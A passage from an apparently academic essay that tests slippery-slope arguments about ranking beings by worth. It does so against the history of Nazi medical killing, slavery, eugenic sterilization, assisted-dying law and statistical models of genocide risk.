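The country has to compare the risks. Suppose the chance of atrocity over the next century is 3 percent if it refuses and 2 percent if it agrees. Agreeing is then one percentage point safer. But if either estimate could easily be wrong by two points, the country can conclude very little from the comparison. It should then give more weight to reasons it is surer of, such as how much the experiments hurt the chimpanzees and what they contribute to medicine.

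Nobody should be too confident about such estimates. David Enoch argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that these arguments rely on people being bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. People are also bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so there is a slippery-slope argument against using them. We needn't give them up entirely, but someone who doesn't trust officials to keep distinguishing chimpanzees from disabled people should be modest about her own ability to judge which policy is more likely to lead to atrocity.

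The country may also be able to make one of the slopes less slippery. Volokh says that constitutional rights can make people more willing to accept small changes, because they worry less about where the changes will lead. A constitution that guaranteed basic rights to every human being, whatever their capacities, could reduce the danger of protecting chimpanzees. Kymlicka and Carruthers could both support this guarantee, for different reasons. It wouldn't stop a government willing to ignore the constitution. Defenders of the capacities view would also have to accept that some humans would have more legal protection than animals with similar minds, but they might reasonably think the guarantee was worth it.

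## Did the idea of "life unworthy of life" lead to Nazi mass killing?

Leo Alexander advised the American prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, and his account of the doctors' crimes became the classic slippery-slope argument about ranking human beings. In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, Alexander (1949) wrote that the crimes "had started from small beginnings". Doctors came to believe that some lives were not worth living, at first only those of the severely and chronically sick. They gradually widened the category to include people who were unproductive, then people who were politically or racially unwanted, and finally all non-Germans. He thought this process began with the doctors' attitude toward patients with no prospect of rehabilitation, which he called the "infinitely small wedged-in lever".

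Alexander claims that a low opinion of incurable patients led doctors to kill them, and that this killing grew into the murder of Jews and other peoples. Historians have found a good deal of evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to defend, although some of the same men carried out both sets of murders.

### Binding and Hoche's proposal

The legal scholar Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche made the phrase "life unworthy of living" notorious two years after Germany lost the First World War. Binding and Hoche (1920), in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living*, asked whether the law should allow the killing of people whose lives had lost all value for themselves and for society. As Wright explains, Binding had three groups in mind:

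1. Dying or fatally injured people who understand their situation and ask for death.
2. "Incurable idiots", who in his opinion wanted neither to live nor to die.
3. People of sound mind who have fallen into a coma after a severe injury and would have asked for death if they could.

Binding ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live, and he proposed that a panel of three experts review each request.

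The pamphlet argued both for mercy and for getting rid of people it considered a burden. Helping someone in the first group to die doesn't require ranking people by worth. A soldier who shoots a dying comrade at his request may value the man's life as highly as his own. But nobody in the second group had asked to die, and Binding wrote about them with open contempt. He contrasted the thousands of young men dead on the battlefields with the care that asylums gave to lives he considered worthless or even "of negative value". Hoche called such patients "mentally dead" and thought that killing them would be useful to a country short of money.

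Jost, an earlier German writer on the subject, had combined the same two arguments, mercy and usefulness to society, in 1895. Wright notes that Jost's immediate proposal covered only incurable patients who freely asked to die, though Jost also counted the benefit to society. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, thinks Jost was mainly concerned with the state's right to kill for the health of the nation. Jost's work and the later one both gave the two reasons from the beginning, so neither started from mercy and moved toward usefulness later.

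It is well documented that Germans widely discussed the 1920 pamphlet, that most doctors still rejected its proposals in the 1920s, and that men who took part in the later killings cited it in their defense after the war. Wright infers that the pamphlet helped create a climate in which doctors could accept killing patients. That is plausible, but the defendants had reason to cite a distinguished professor whether or not he had influenced them.

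### From sterilization to killing

On July 14, 1933, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor, his government passed a law that allowed special courts to order the sterilization of people with schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness, severe alcoholism or "congenital feeblemindedness", among other conditions. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that doctors forcibly sterilized between 310,000 and 350,000 people. Feeblemindedness accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the operations. The diagnosis was so vague that doctors and judges could apply it to people they considered antisocial, and to many Sinti and Roma, so this category did spread in the way Alexander's argument requires.

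The compulsory sterilization law drew partly on a 1932 draft, written before Hitler took power, that would have allowed only voluntary sterilization. We can only infer whether the draft made the compulsory law more likely, since the new government might have written one anyway.

The killing of children began in 1939. *The Medical Professional Elimination Program* (Weisz and Hemstreet, 2024) describes how the parents of a severely disabled baby asked doctors at a Leipzig hospital to end the baby's life. The doctors refused to act without Hitler's permission. Hitler sent his physician, Karl Brandt, who found that the baby was blind and had only one limb, and quickly approved the killing. The regime then built an organization to kill other disabled children.

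A program for adults soon followed. Historians call it T4, after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. According to Alexander, state institutions had to fill in a questionnaire for every patient who had been ill for at least five years and couldn't work. Experts, most of them professors of psychiatry, then chose which patients to kill without seeing them. One expert reviewed 2,109 questionnaires between November 14 and December 1, 1940, or about 117 a day. Buses took the chosen patients to killing centers, where staff gassed them and falsified their death certificates.

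Wright cites the historian Henry Friedlander's estimate that the official program killed 70,000 people before Hitler ordered it stopped in 1941, and that staff in hospitals and institutions killed at least as many afterward. Czech and colleagues put the total at 230,000 or more, including the occupied countries.

The patient Wilhelm Werner went through both stages. Doctors had diagnosed him with "idiocy", and they sterilized him sometime between 1934 and 1938. He recorded this in more than 40 drawings. In 1940 the authorities emptied his asylum to make room for an elite Nazi school and sent him to a T4 center, where he died in the gas chamber.

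Cases like Werner's show that the same kinds of diagnosis, and often the same institutions, served both programs, but not that performing sterilizations made doctors willing to kill. Hanauske-Abel (1996), in *Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion*, found the phrase "extermination of life not worth living" in an article in Germany's main medical journal from August 19, 1933, only five weeks after the government passed the sterilization law. At least one contributor therefore had killing in mind before doctors had much time to get used to sterilizing people. Other countries also sterilized people by force but did not build killing centers.

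There is better evidence that killing made further killing easier for those involved. The neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden, who collected brains from the killing centers, told Alexander that many doctors left the selection of patients to nurses and attendants. He said the work brutalized the nurses until they were picking out patients they disliked. Hallervorden had reason to blame other people, but his account describes the kind of change in attitude that slippery-slope arguments usually assume without evidence.

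### From the hospitals to the extermination camps

T4 supplied trained staff and methods for the murder of Jews. Czech and colleagues report that its personnel moved to the camps of Operation Reinhardt, the plan to exterminate the Jews of German-occupied Poland, and that their expertise contributed to the murder of 1.7 million Jews. One method was to disguise a gas chamber as a shower room, which patients in the German centers had entered calmly, carrying soap and towels.

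Irmfried Eberl's career shows how direct the connection could be. Weisz and Hemstreet report that this young doctor oversaw the killing of 9,772 patients at Brandenburg and then ran a similar center at Bernburg, where 8,601 more people died. In 1942 he took command of the Treblinka extermination camp, where he sometimes walked around in a white coat to keep the prisoners calm. About 280,000 people died there in six weeks. His superiors then dismissed him because he had failed to arrange to dispose of the bodies.

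T4 therefore made the later murders easier to carry out, much as a gun register would make confiscation easier. But it doesn't follow that the regime wanted to kill Jews because its doctors had grown used to killing patients. Eberl came from a family that believed in Aryan superiority, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1931, while still a student.

Alexander also reports that the regime sent psychiatrists into concentration camps to pick out political prisoners and members of racial minorities and give them diagnoses that would send them to the killing centers. Some prisoners who had been active in the Czech underground were given the diagnosis "inveterate German hater". This expanded the category of the incurably sick, but presumably no psychiatrist sincerely believed that resisting the Germans was an illness. Alexander thinks Nazi leaders expected the public to accept the killing of sick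 people more readily than political murder. If so, they were using the lower status of the sick as a cover for killing people they already wanted dead. Ranking the sick lower still endangered others, because it gave the regime an excuse to kill them.

### Uselessness and ancestry

Nazi propagandists called disabled people "useless eaters", and the regime's case against them was mostly about their usefulness. T4's questionnaires concerned patients who couldn't work. A widely used mathematics textbook gave high school students problems about the cost of caring for the chronically sick. Health offices also compiled registers of people's supposed hereditary value, and Vienna's register covered 767,000 of about two million inhabitants. Czech and colleagues found that officials judged a person's value mainly in economic terms and then inferred biological quality from it. Officials might class a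 man as hereditarily inferior because he was poor, then explain his poverty by his heredity.

The Nazi regime persecuted Jews for their ancestry, including many who were extremely useful by any ordinary standard. The German Society for Internal Medicine, for example, had elected Leopold Lichtwitz, one of its most renowned members, to chair its 1933 congress, but then refused him the chair because he was "non-Aryan". Nazi ideologists blamed Jews for spreading the idea of human equality and saw them as a powerful enemy, which is a very different reason for killing people than seeing them as a burden.

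The order of events also contradicts Alexander's account. The main medical associations moved against their Jewish members in March 1933, before the sterilization law and six years before T4. The persecution of Jews was therefore already under way, so it did not gradually grow out of contempt for the incurably sick. In 1937 the regime also began sterilizing 600 to 800 children whose mothers were German and whose fathers were soldiers from the French colonies. It did so purely because of their ancestry, which even the 1933 sterilization law did not authorize.

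The two grounds overlapped. T4's questionnaire asked for the patient's race, and many Roma were diagnosed as feebleminded. According to Czech and colleagues, Nazi ideology held that a person's worth depended on their value to the *Volk*, or German people, which meant both racial purity and the ability to contribute. That doctrine could have led to both sets of murders without one causing the other, although T4 made the extermination camps more efficient.

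The German case therefore gives equally strong reasons to fear a state that ranks people by usefulness and one that ranks them by descent. It gives much weaker support to the idea that one kind of ranking leads by itself to the other.

### How quickly German doctors moved

Hanauske-Abel thinks a slippery slope does not describe what happened even in the medical profession. He examined what leading German medical journals published in 1933 and found that the profession had acted quickly and enthusiastically. Its two largest associations had petitioned the democratic government for a sterilization law in November 1932. They acted against their Jewish members about a month before the first government decree aimed at Jewish doctors. By 1937 the head of the profession, himself a Nazi, was complaining to Hitler that doctors were sterilizing whole families whose members had too little schooling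 to pass an intelligence test, and the party then restrained the doctors.

Doctors also gained financially. Their average taxable income fell by 34 percent in the Depression, then rose by 25 percent by 1935 as they took over the positions of expelled Jewish colleagues. Hanauske-Abel concludes that political, scientific and economic interests converged in 1933 and produced an abrupt change. He dislikes the slope metaphor partly because it suggests that the doctors slipped into what they did, when they chose to do it.

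The journals may exaggerate this enthusiasm, since editors were unlikely to print dissent while the government was locking up its opponents. Many private doctors quietly failed to report patients for sterilization. Czech and colleagues know of no documented case in which the authorities punished a doctor for this, so doctors who cooperated had more freedom to refuse than they later claimed.

In another article, *Historical Analogies, Slippery Slopes, and the Question of Euthanasia* (2000), Wright objects that Hanauske-Abel ignores what happened before 1933. This is fair, because a profession that asked for a sterilization law in 1932 had clearly been thinking about it for some time. The objection about choice isn't decisive either, because a slippery-slope argument can allow that people choose each step freely, as long as the earlier steps make the later ones more likely. Hanauske-Abel does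 refute the claim that German doctors drifted into collaboration without noticing. Defenders of Alexander can still argue that the slope began earlier, in 1895 or 1920, but if a slope can run for forty years and include sudden leaps, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

### Dictatorship and war

Some of what Alexander attributes to doctors' attitudes may have depended on Hitler's dictatorship. Binding and Hoche published their proposal in a democracy, and no government adopted it in the 13 years before Hitler took power. Even under Hitler, the organizers of T4 worked in secret and lied to the victims' families. They would have had less need for this if the public had shared their view of disabled people.

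The program didn't stay secret. In December 1939 a judge in Frankfurt wrote that children near the asylums recognized the buses and called out that more people were on their way to be gassed. He added that people were asking whether the elderly would be next. They were making a slippery-slope argument, and with good reason, since infirm elderly patients did die in the program.

Historians disagree about why Hitler ordered the killing program stopped in 1941. Lifton and Friedlander emphasized public opposition, but others, including Michael Burleigh and Götz Aly, dispute this explanation. If opposition did force Hitler to act, public protest can check such a program even in a dictatorship. But protest didn't save the patients who died in hospitals afterward.

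War also contributed to the killing. *Attitudes toward Life and Death*, a teaching resource from Facing History and Ourselves, quotes the historian Doris Bergen, who thinks the First World War persuaded many Europeans that human life was "cheap and expendable". Binding's comparison between dead soldiers and living patients is consistent with her view. Hitler's order to kill adult patients is dated September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. In Poland and the Soviet Union, SS units and others then killed about 40,000 psychiatric patients by shooting, gas and explosives. Those killings had little to do with any gradual change in the attitudes of Polish or Soviet doctors.

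Alexander's best evidence that the first step mattered comes from the occupied Netherlands. In December 1941 the German governor issued an order that described restoring patients' fitness as a "public task" for doctors. The order sounded fairly harmless, but the doctors saw that it would make them focus on getting people back to work, and they refused to comply. They gave up their licenses, treated patients in secret, and kept refusing even after the Germans sent 100 of them to concentration camps. Alexander reports that no Dutch doctor took part in any euthanasia killing.

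The Dutch doctors' courage shows that a profession could resist. It is less clear that they succeeded because they had never accepted the idea of a life not worth living, since they also had the ordinary motive of defying an invader. Refusing what Alexander considered the first step kept them from killing their patients, but the Germans had other reasons to kill and still murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands.

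These explanations are compatible. Binding and Hoche's idea may have suggested whom to kill, while dictatorship and war made it possible to kill them. If so, the idea helped cause the killing but would not have been enough by itself, and anyone who wants to prevent a repetition has good reason to defend free courts and newspapers as well as oppose the idea.

### Singer's reply

Peter Singer believes that some lives are not worth living, so Alexander's argument applies directly to him. In the 1979 edition of *Practical Ethics*, which Wright quotes, Singer replies that the Nazi program was not euthanasia in the proper sense, because it "was not motivated by concern for the suffering of those killed". The Nazis killed people for the benefit of the state. Singer would allow doctors to end a life only for the sake of the person living it, or when a life of suffering has no pleasure or self-awareness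 to redeem it. His criteria would never cover someone who is aware of existing and can think about their own situation.

The facts mostly support Singer's description of T4. The questions Alexander lists from the form covered the patient's race, visitors and source of financial support. His list includes no questions about pain or whether the patient wanted to die. The victims included people with multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease, many of whom must have understood their situation.

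Hilliard (2000), in *The Moral and Legal Status of Physician-Assisted Death*, defends a similar distinction. He thinks doctors should consider the burdens patients experience, not those they place on society, and that Binding and Hoche's talk of "negative value" has no place in such decisions. In the terms used here, a doctor who thinks painful treatment would only make a dying woman's last months worse is judging what is good for her, while one who wants her bed for a more productive patient is ranking her.

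Wright accepts that T4 was not meant to relieve suffering, but he thinks Singer's reply misses the question of whether approval of genuine mercy killing helped create the conditions for other kinds of killing. The regime evidently thought such approval was useful. It promoted a film, *I Accuse*, in which a doctor kills his wife, who has multiple sclerosis, while soft piano music plays. A government can more easily pass off murder as mercy killing if the public already approves of mercy killing. But this gives only limited support to Alexander's view, because a government could disguise murder as anything people approve of, including ordinary medical care. For example, the company that drove patients to their deaths called itself the "Charitable Transport Company for the Sick".

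The baby in Leipzig is a harder case for Singer, who thinks doctors may kill some severely disabled newborns at their parents' request. He argues that newborns have a weaker claim to life because they are not self-aware. These parents asked for their baby to be killed, and the regime may have agreed out of something like pity. Yet an organization that killed children on a large scale began with this case. Singer could reply that a dictator made the decision and no independent court reviewed it. It is also unclear whether the case changed anyone's mind or merely gave the regime an opportunity to do what it already wanted.

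This sort of distinction did not reassure German disability groups. When Singer accepted invitations to lecture in Germany in the late 1980s, they protested until the organizers canceled his appearances. One of their representatives said, "We cannot tolerate that people should speak about whether we may live or not." Binding had also promised to spare anyone who wanted to live, but his promise protected nobody because the Nazis never adopted that restriction. Their crimes therefore show that even a careful author can't control which of his conclusions other people will use, but not that such a rule would fail if a government tried to enforce it.

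### The animal-protection law of 1933

Hitler's government gave animals strong legal protection in the same year that it legalized forced sterilization. The historian Robert Proctor, whom Wright quotes, found that Nazi members of the Prussian parliament were calling for a ban on experiments on live animals in early 1933. Hanauske-Abel calls the new animal-protection law "most stringent" and notes that it restricted research. Meanwhile, the government stopped enforcing Germany's unusually advanced rules on experiments with human beings.

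Nazi Germany's animal protection law didn't stop doctors at Dachau from immersing prisoners in ice water to see how long they took to die. This one case refutes the claim that a society that protects animals will treat people decently. Kant's more modest claim, that cruelty to animals tends to make people crueler to each other, survives because it allows for exceptions. Passing a law is also fairly weak evidence that people have become kinder.

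Some defenders of the species line might draw the opposite lesson, that the Nazis degraded human beings by raising the status of animals. They would have to show that regard for animals caused Germans to think less of Jews or disabled people. Binding had already called asylum patients worthless in 1920, and his reasons concerned money and dead soldiers, not animals. German antisemitism was older still. Britain had restricted experiments on animals since 1876, and nothing comparable to the Nazi killings followed there.

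The doctors at Dachau used prisoners because the armed forces wanted to know how long men could survive in the North Sea, and because nobody with power objected. Protecting animals could have harmed people directly if scientists who couldn't experiment on animals had turned to prisoners instead, but German scientists continued to use animals. Alexander mentions a plant extract that the researcher Madaus and his co-workers tested on animals before others studied it as a way to sterilize people.

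The regime never treated animals as the equals of people, either. Germans went on raising pigs for slaughter, so there was still a class of beings whom anyone could kill for convenience. The law gave some animals in that class more protection, while the regime was taking away the protection that disabled people and Jews had as human beings. A government can do either without the other, and in Germany people died because they had lost that protection.

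## Slavery, sterilization and assisted dying as further tests

Alexander drew his argument from Germany, where the state both ranked people and murdered them. Other histories fit the argument less well. The belief in racial inferiority may have followed Atlantic slavery rather than caused it. The United States and Sweden sterilized tens of thousands of people whom officials considered inferior, but neither country went on to set up a program to kill them.

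### Did racism come before slavery?

If slavery followed the numbered argument, Europeans first came to see Africans as inferior and then enslaved them. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that planters in the Americas bought Africans because they wanted cheap labor, and that racism was a consequence of slavery.

The American historian Barbara Fields takes a similar view. In early Virginia, planters beat English servants and traded their contracts, while some Africans gained their freedom and owned land. Fields thinks Americans worked out a full theory of racial inferiority only around the time of their Revolution, when a society that had taken inequality for granted began to call liberty a natural right and had to explain how it could still hold slaves.

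Other historians think prejudice came earlier. Winthrop Jordan found that English people already associated blackness with evil, and Africans with savagery, before they owned many slaves. In his view, prejudice and slavery strengthened each other. David Eltis argues that European convicts and vagrants would have cost less to ship than Africans, yet no colonial power made them and their descendants slaves for life. This is the best evidence that ranking came first, because a planter who cared only about cost would have wanted the cheaper slaves. But the distinction Eltis describes was between insiders and outsiders, which people can make without a theory of race.

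If Eric Williams and Fields are right, the slippery-slope argument is much weaker here. Persuading planters in 1620 that Africans were their equals might not have stopped them from buying slaves, since they also beat servants from their own nation. A defender of the argument could reply that owning a woman already means giving her interests less weight than her owner's, so ranking can't have come later than slavery. That is true, but it makes the first ranking and the atrocity the same event, so one can't have led to the other.

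The belief that Black people were inferior could still prolong slavery without having started it. By the 1830s, defenders of American slavery were calling it a benefit to people who supposedly couldn't govern themselves. The belief outlasted slavery, and white legislators used it to justify segregation. An abolitionist in 1840 therefore had good reason to attack the belief, whatever its role in slavery's origins two centuries earlier.

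Slaveholders depended on human capacities that they knew enslaved people had. They valued workers who could learn, and they counted on women to bear children. The historian Walter Johnson therefore finds it misleading to say that slavery "dehumanized" its victims, as people often do, or that slaveholders had to stop seeing enslaved people as human before they could be so cruel to them, as some historians suppose. Johnson also objects that calling these acts "inhuman" lets people today separate themselves from the perpetrators, when history suggests that such violence is quite typical of human beings.

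A whip controls only someone who can feel pain and fear more of it. A slaveholder would therefore have had little use for one if he really believed, as some white people claimed, that Black people hardly felt pain. If he knew how much a whipping hurt and gave the pain no weight against his cotton crop, he was plainly ranking enslaved people as less worthy. So Johnson's argument doesn't show that ranking wasn't to blame. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that better knowledge of other beings' capacities will protect them.

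### Sterilization without mass killing

Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, and about 30 other states followed. Doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws, roughly a third of them in California. The usual grounds were insanity, epilepsy or "feeblemindedness", and officials also argued that these people's children would burden taxpayers. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's plan to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as feebleminded, along with her mother and her baby.

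Sweden passed its first sterilization law in 1934 and added an "asocial" way of life to the grounds in 1941. Doctors had sterilized about 63,000 people by 1975, more than nine in ten of them women. Many had signed a form. But officials could make the operation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion, so historians disagree about how many women really consented.

Neither the United States nor Sweden began killing the people it had been sterilizing. In 1942 the neurologist Foster Kennedy argued in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* for killing some severely disabled children, but the psychiatrist Leo Kanner opposed him in the same issue, and no state adopted the proposal. American states gave up compulsory sterilization gradually, mostly by the 1970s, after geneticists had rejected much of the science behind it. Sweden replaced its law in 1975 with one that required consent,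 and began compensating victims in 1999.

These programs show that a modern state can rank people by supposed hereditary worth for decades and then stop. But ranking isn't shown to be safe just because two countries avoided mass killing, since it could still raise the risk. Large-scale sterilization is also an atrocity in its own right under the numbered argument. A woman in North Carolina or Uppsala who lost the chance to have children because an official thought little of her was therefore already a victim of atrocity, even though others elsewhere suffered worse.

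The Swedish law of 1941 also widened the class of people at risk, as the argument predicts. But neither country went on from sterilizing people to killing them. Both were stable democracies, and neither fought a war on its own mainland during these years, which may have mattered more than what their doctors believed.

### Assisted dying in practice

Assisted dying tests a different part of the argument, because a law can let patients ask for death without ranking anyone's worth. A common fear is that voluntary euthanasia will lead doctors to kill patients who haven't asked to die. This is called *non-voluntary euthanasia* when the patient is unable to ask, and *involuntary euthanasia* when the patient is competent and doesn't want to die.

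The Netherlands has the longest record: its courts began to tolerate voluntary euthanasia in 1984, and a statute followed in 2002. When researchers first surveyed Dutch doctors about deaths in 1990, they found about 1,000 cases in which doctors had given lethal drugs to patients who had made no explicit request. Most of these patients lacked the capacity to decide, but a significant minority had full or partial capacity. Opponents of euthanasia have cited the figure ever since.

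Later surveys don't show the predicted rise. Cases in which doctors ended a patient's life without an explicit request made up about 0.8 percent of all Dutch deaths in 1990, 0.7 percent in 1995 and 2001, 0.4 percent in 2005, 0.2 percent in 2010 and 0.3 percent in 2015. Over the same 25 years, euthanasia on request grew from 1.7 to 4.5 percent of deaths. If accepting voluntary euthanasia had made doctors careless about consent, both figures should have risen.

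Nobody carried out a survey before the courts began to tolerate euthanasia, so the surveys cannot show whether the 1,000 deaths in 1990 resulted from six years of tolerance or whether doctors had been ending lives in this way all along. *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?* adds that doctors can also end lives by withdrawing treatment or by deep sedation, so a fall in one category may partly reflect a move to another. Both sides have many figures to choose from, and the paper describes them as in "a continual struggle to out-narrate one another".

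Eligibility for assisted dying has widened in Belgium and Canada. In 2014 Belgium removed the age limit for terminally ill minors who understand what they are asking for. Canada legalized assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, then dropped that condition in 2021. It planned to include people whose only condition is a mental illness, but in 2024 Parliament postponed this until March 2027. Under all of these changes, the patient must still ask for assisted dying.

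Consent doesn't answer every worry about assisted dying. Disability groups object to Canada's rule, in place since 2021, that people who are not dying can qualify only if they have a serious illness or disability. If an able-bodied person says he wants to die, people try to prevent his suicide, whereas a disabled person who says the same may be offered help to die. The groups conclude that the state values disabled lives less. Supporters answer that each patient judges only his own life. That is true of the individual decision, but the legislature chose which conditions make a wish to die reasonable.

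In the Netherlands, some of the widening did remove the need for a request. Appeal courts ruled in 1996 that killing suffering, disabled newborns was lawful, and doctors later wrote rules for such cases, known as the Groningen Protocol. Since 2024, Dutch rules have also covered children between one and twelve who are dying and suffering unbearably. A 2020 Supreme Court ruling on patients with advanced dementia is an intermediate case, because it allows a doctor to act on a request the patient wrote while still competent. Very few children are involved, but someone who predicted in 1984 that the Dutch would come to accept some killing without a request was right.

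### Keown's logical argument

John Keown thinks the case for voluntary euthanasia also supports non-voluntary euthanasia, whatever the surveys show. His argument is a logical slippery slope, which starts from the doctor's judgment that a patient who asks to die would be better off dead. In *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022), he connects this judgment to *beneficence*, the doctor's duty to benefit the patient. Supporters of voluntary euthanasia appeal to beneficence as well as to the patient's choice. But doctors also have this duty to patients who can't consent, such as an unconscious man who will die unless a surgeon removes his diseased kidney. Keown argues that if death benefits a patient who asks for it, beneficence alone would justify killing a patient who suffers in the same way but can't ask.

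Keown illustrates this with twin brothers who have the same painful terminal illness and suffer equally. Only one is competent, and he asks for a lethal injection for both of them. Keown asks why a doctor who agrees that death would be a merciful release for the first twin should deny the same benefit to the second. Like other logical slopes, the argument doesn't settle whether she should kill both or neither.

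Several philosophers and lawyers reply that choice and benefit are both necessary. Gerald Dworkin compares euthanasia to destroying a painting that he owns. Someone might think this permissible only if he agrees and the painting is not a great work of art. It doesn't follow that anyone may destroy his bad paintings without his consent. Hallvard Lillehammer and Stephen Smith make the same point against Keown, and they are right as a matter of logic, because a person can consistently hold that both conditions are required.

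Keown answers that these critics assert the double requirement without defending it. Destroying a man's painting doesn't benefit him, whereas supporters of euthanasia say death benefits the patient. If a man's shed is about to set fire to his house while he is away, his neighbor may knock it down without asking. Smith says we don't know what the second twin wants, but Keown replies that nobody would refuse him painkillers for that reason.

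The comparison with painkillers is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can stop giving painkillers after a mistake but can't reverse a death. A competent patient's request is also the best evidence anyone has that his life has become unbearable to him, so requiring it protects people from doctors who misjudge lives unlike their own. This gives the critics the defense that Keown says they lack, but it depends on uncertainty. It is therefore weak for a newborn in constant, untreatable pain, whose suffering is in little doubt and who has no prospect of making a request. Margaret Battin, who says that mercy and choice must both apply before a doctor has a duty to help, has also defended ending the lives of some suffering newborns.

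*Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?* defends a more modest version, without the claim that the doctor must treat the twins identically. On this version, if she can ever judge that a patient would be better off dead, she can sometimes judge this of a patient who can't ask, and so non-voluntary euthanasia is acceptable in principle. The paper also criticizes another of Keown's arguments, that if choice alone justified euthanasia, doctors couldn't limit it to patients who suffer unbearably. That may be true, but this argument depends on doctors making no judgment about benefit, while the argument about the twins depends on their making one, so Keown can't consistently use both.

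Keown's argument is a poor fit for the fear that ranking leads to atrocity, because it depends on not ranking patients. The doctor kills the second twin because she thinks his suffering matters as much as his brother's. Dutch researchers argued similarly in 1993 that if euthanasia was justified for suffering patients who had capacity, it was justified for those without it. Keown doesn't claim that the argument extends to killing people who want to live, and it doesn't support killing them for the benefit of others.

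### Harff's model of genocide

Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) is the best-known comparison of crises that ended in mass killing with crises that didn't. She examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to *genocide* or *politicide*. In a genocide the killers define their victims mainly by communal characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and in a politicide mainly by their political opposition.

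One of the risk factors she tested was an *exclusionary ideology* among the rulers, which she defined as a belief system with some overriding purpose or principle that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. After adjusting for the other factors, countries whose rulers held such an ideology had about 2.5 times the odds of mass killing, and autocracies had about 3.4 times the odds. In her model, a country in crisis with none of the six risk factors had a 2.8 percent chance of mass killing. The chance was 6.9 percent with an exclusionary ideology alone, 9 percent with autocracy alone and 90 percent with all six factors.

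The model classified about three-quarters of the crises correctly, but it also gave false alarms for 25 of the 91 that didn't lead to mass killing. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) identified a problem with its timing. Suppose that civil wars begin in two countries in 1980, and one of the governments starts a campaign of mass killing in 1986. Harff's method would use data from 1985 for that country and from around 1980 for the other. An analyst in 1980 couldn't have done this, because she wouldn't have known which government would later start killing.

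Hazlett reran the model using data on each country from the year before its crisis began. Each p-value below is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if the factor made no difference, so a smaller value means stronger evidence.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio (Harff) | p-value (Harff) | p-value after correction (Hazlett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater past upheaval | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
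| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| Autocracy | 3.4 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Rulers from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Low trade with other countries | 2.6 | under 0.01 | 0.001 |

The correction strengthened the evidence for ideology and almost eliminated it for two of the other factors. Hazlett also found that ideology helped predict whether mass killing would begin in the following year of a crisis. With everything else at its average, the risk was 0.79 percent without an exclusionary ideology and 2.1 percent with one. Autocracy made no clear difference. The year mattered more than either, with the risk falling from about 3 percent in the mid-1970s to under 0.5 percent in the 2000s for reasons the model doesn't explain.

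This supports the idea that what rulers believe about groups affects how they treat them, but it falls well short of proving that ranking sentient beings leads to atrocity. Harff's category includes apartheid South Africa, which ranked people by ancestry, but also strict Marxism-Leninism, rigid anticommunism and secular nationalism that bars religious parties. A communist official who calls a landlord a class enemy may hate him without thinking him a lower kind of being. Hazlett points out that 25 of the 35 episodes were purely politicides, and he thinks many governments used mass killing as a strategy against opponents they feared. Harff's measure of active discrimination against ethnic groups, which is closer to ranking, had only a weak and uncertain effect (p = 0.24).

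Hindsight may also have biased the classifications. Harff first classified the ideologies herself, and anyone who knows that a regime committed genocide may find its doctrines more sinister. An independent team later repeated the work, which helps, though its members presumably knew some of the outcomes too.

Ideology seems to be most dangerous when combined with a threat. An earlier statistical study, *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, found that involvement in civil war was the most consistent predictor of genocide and politicide. *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?* used data from 1955 to 2010 and found that territorial disputes with other states made mass killing more likely only when leaders held exclusionary ideologies. This could help explain why Sweden and the United States stopped at sterilization, since neither government saw disabled people as a threat to its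 survival. But democracy doesn't protect people the majority excludes. Harff notes that nineteenth-century Australia and the United States had democratic institutions for white people alongside ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples.

A model that fits past cases may still fail on new ones, so the hardest test is to publish a forecast and wait. Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide*, came close to this by using only earlier data to predict onsets from 1988 to 2003. They identified 90.9 percent of the onsets in advance, but had false alarms in about a fifth of the other cases. Their project then published a list of the 15 countries most at risk between 2011 and 2015. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, checked the results. According to the standard database, two episodes began in those years. The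 list had ranked the Central African Republic first, before most observers were worried about it, but had left out Iraq. The other 14 countries were false alarms.

Goldsmith and Butcher's forecast for 2016 to 2020 used regime type, infant mortality, elections, conflict in neighboring countries and state discrimination, among other predictors, but no measure of ideology. This doesn't show that ideology is harmless, since they warn against reading their predictors as causes, and Hazlett says the same of his. But someone trying to prevent a massacre can at least observe a government's treatment of a minority more easily than its private opinion of that minority's worth.

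## Does seeing people as less than human cause violence?

Harff classified the beliefs of rulers, but rulers need other people to do the killing. Many philosophers and psychologists think the killers can do it because they no longer see their victims as fully human. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith calls dehumanization "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence." The psychologists Nick Haslam and Steve Loughnan argue that it makes people less willing to help others and less inhibited about hurting them. If they are right, dehumanization could explain how a society gets from step 3 of the numbered argument, where people fall below the line, to step 4, where others kill them.

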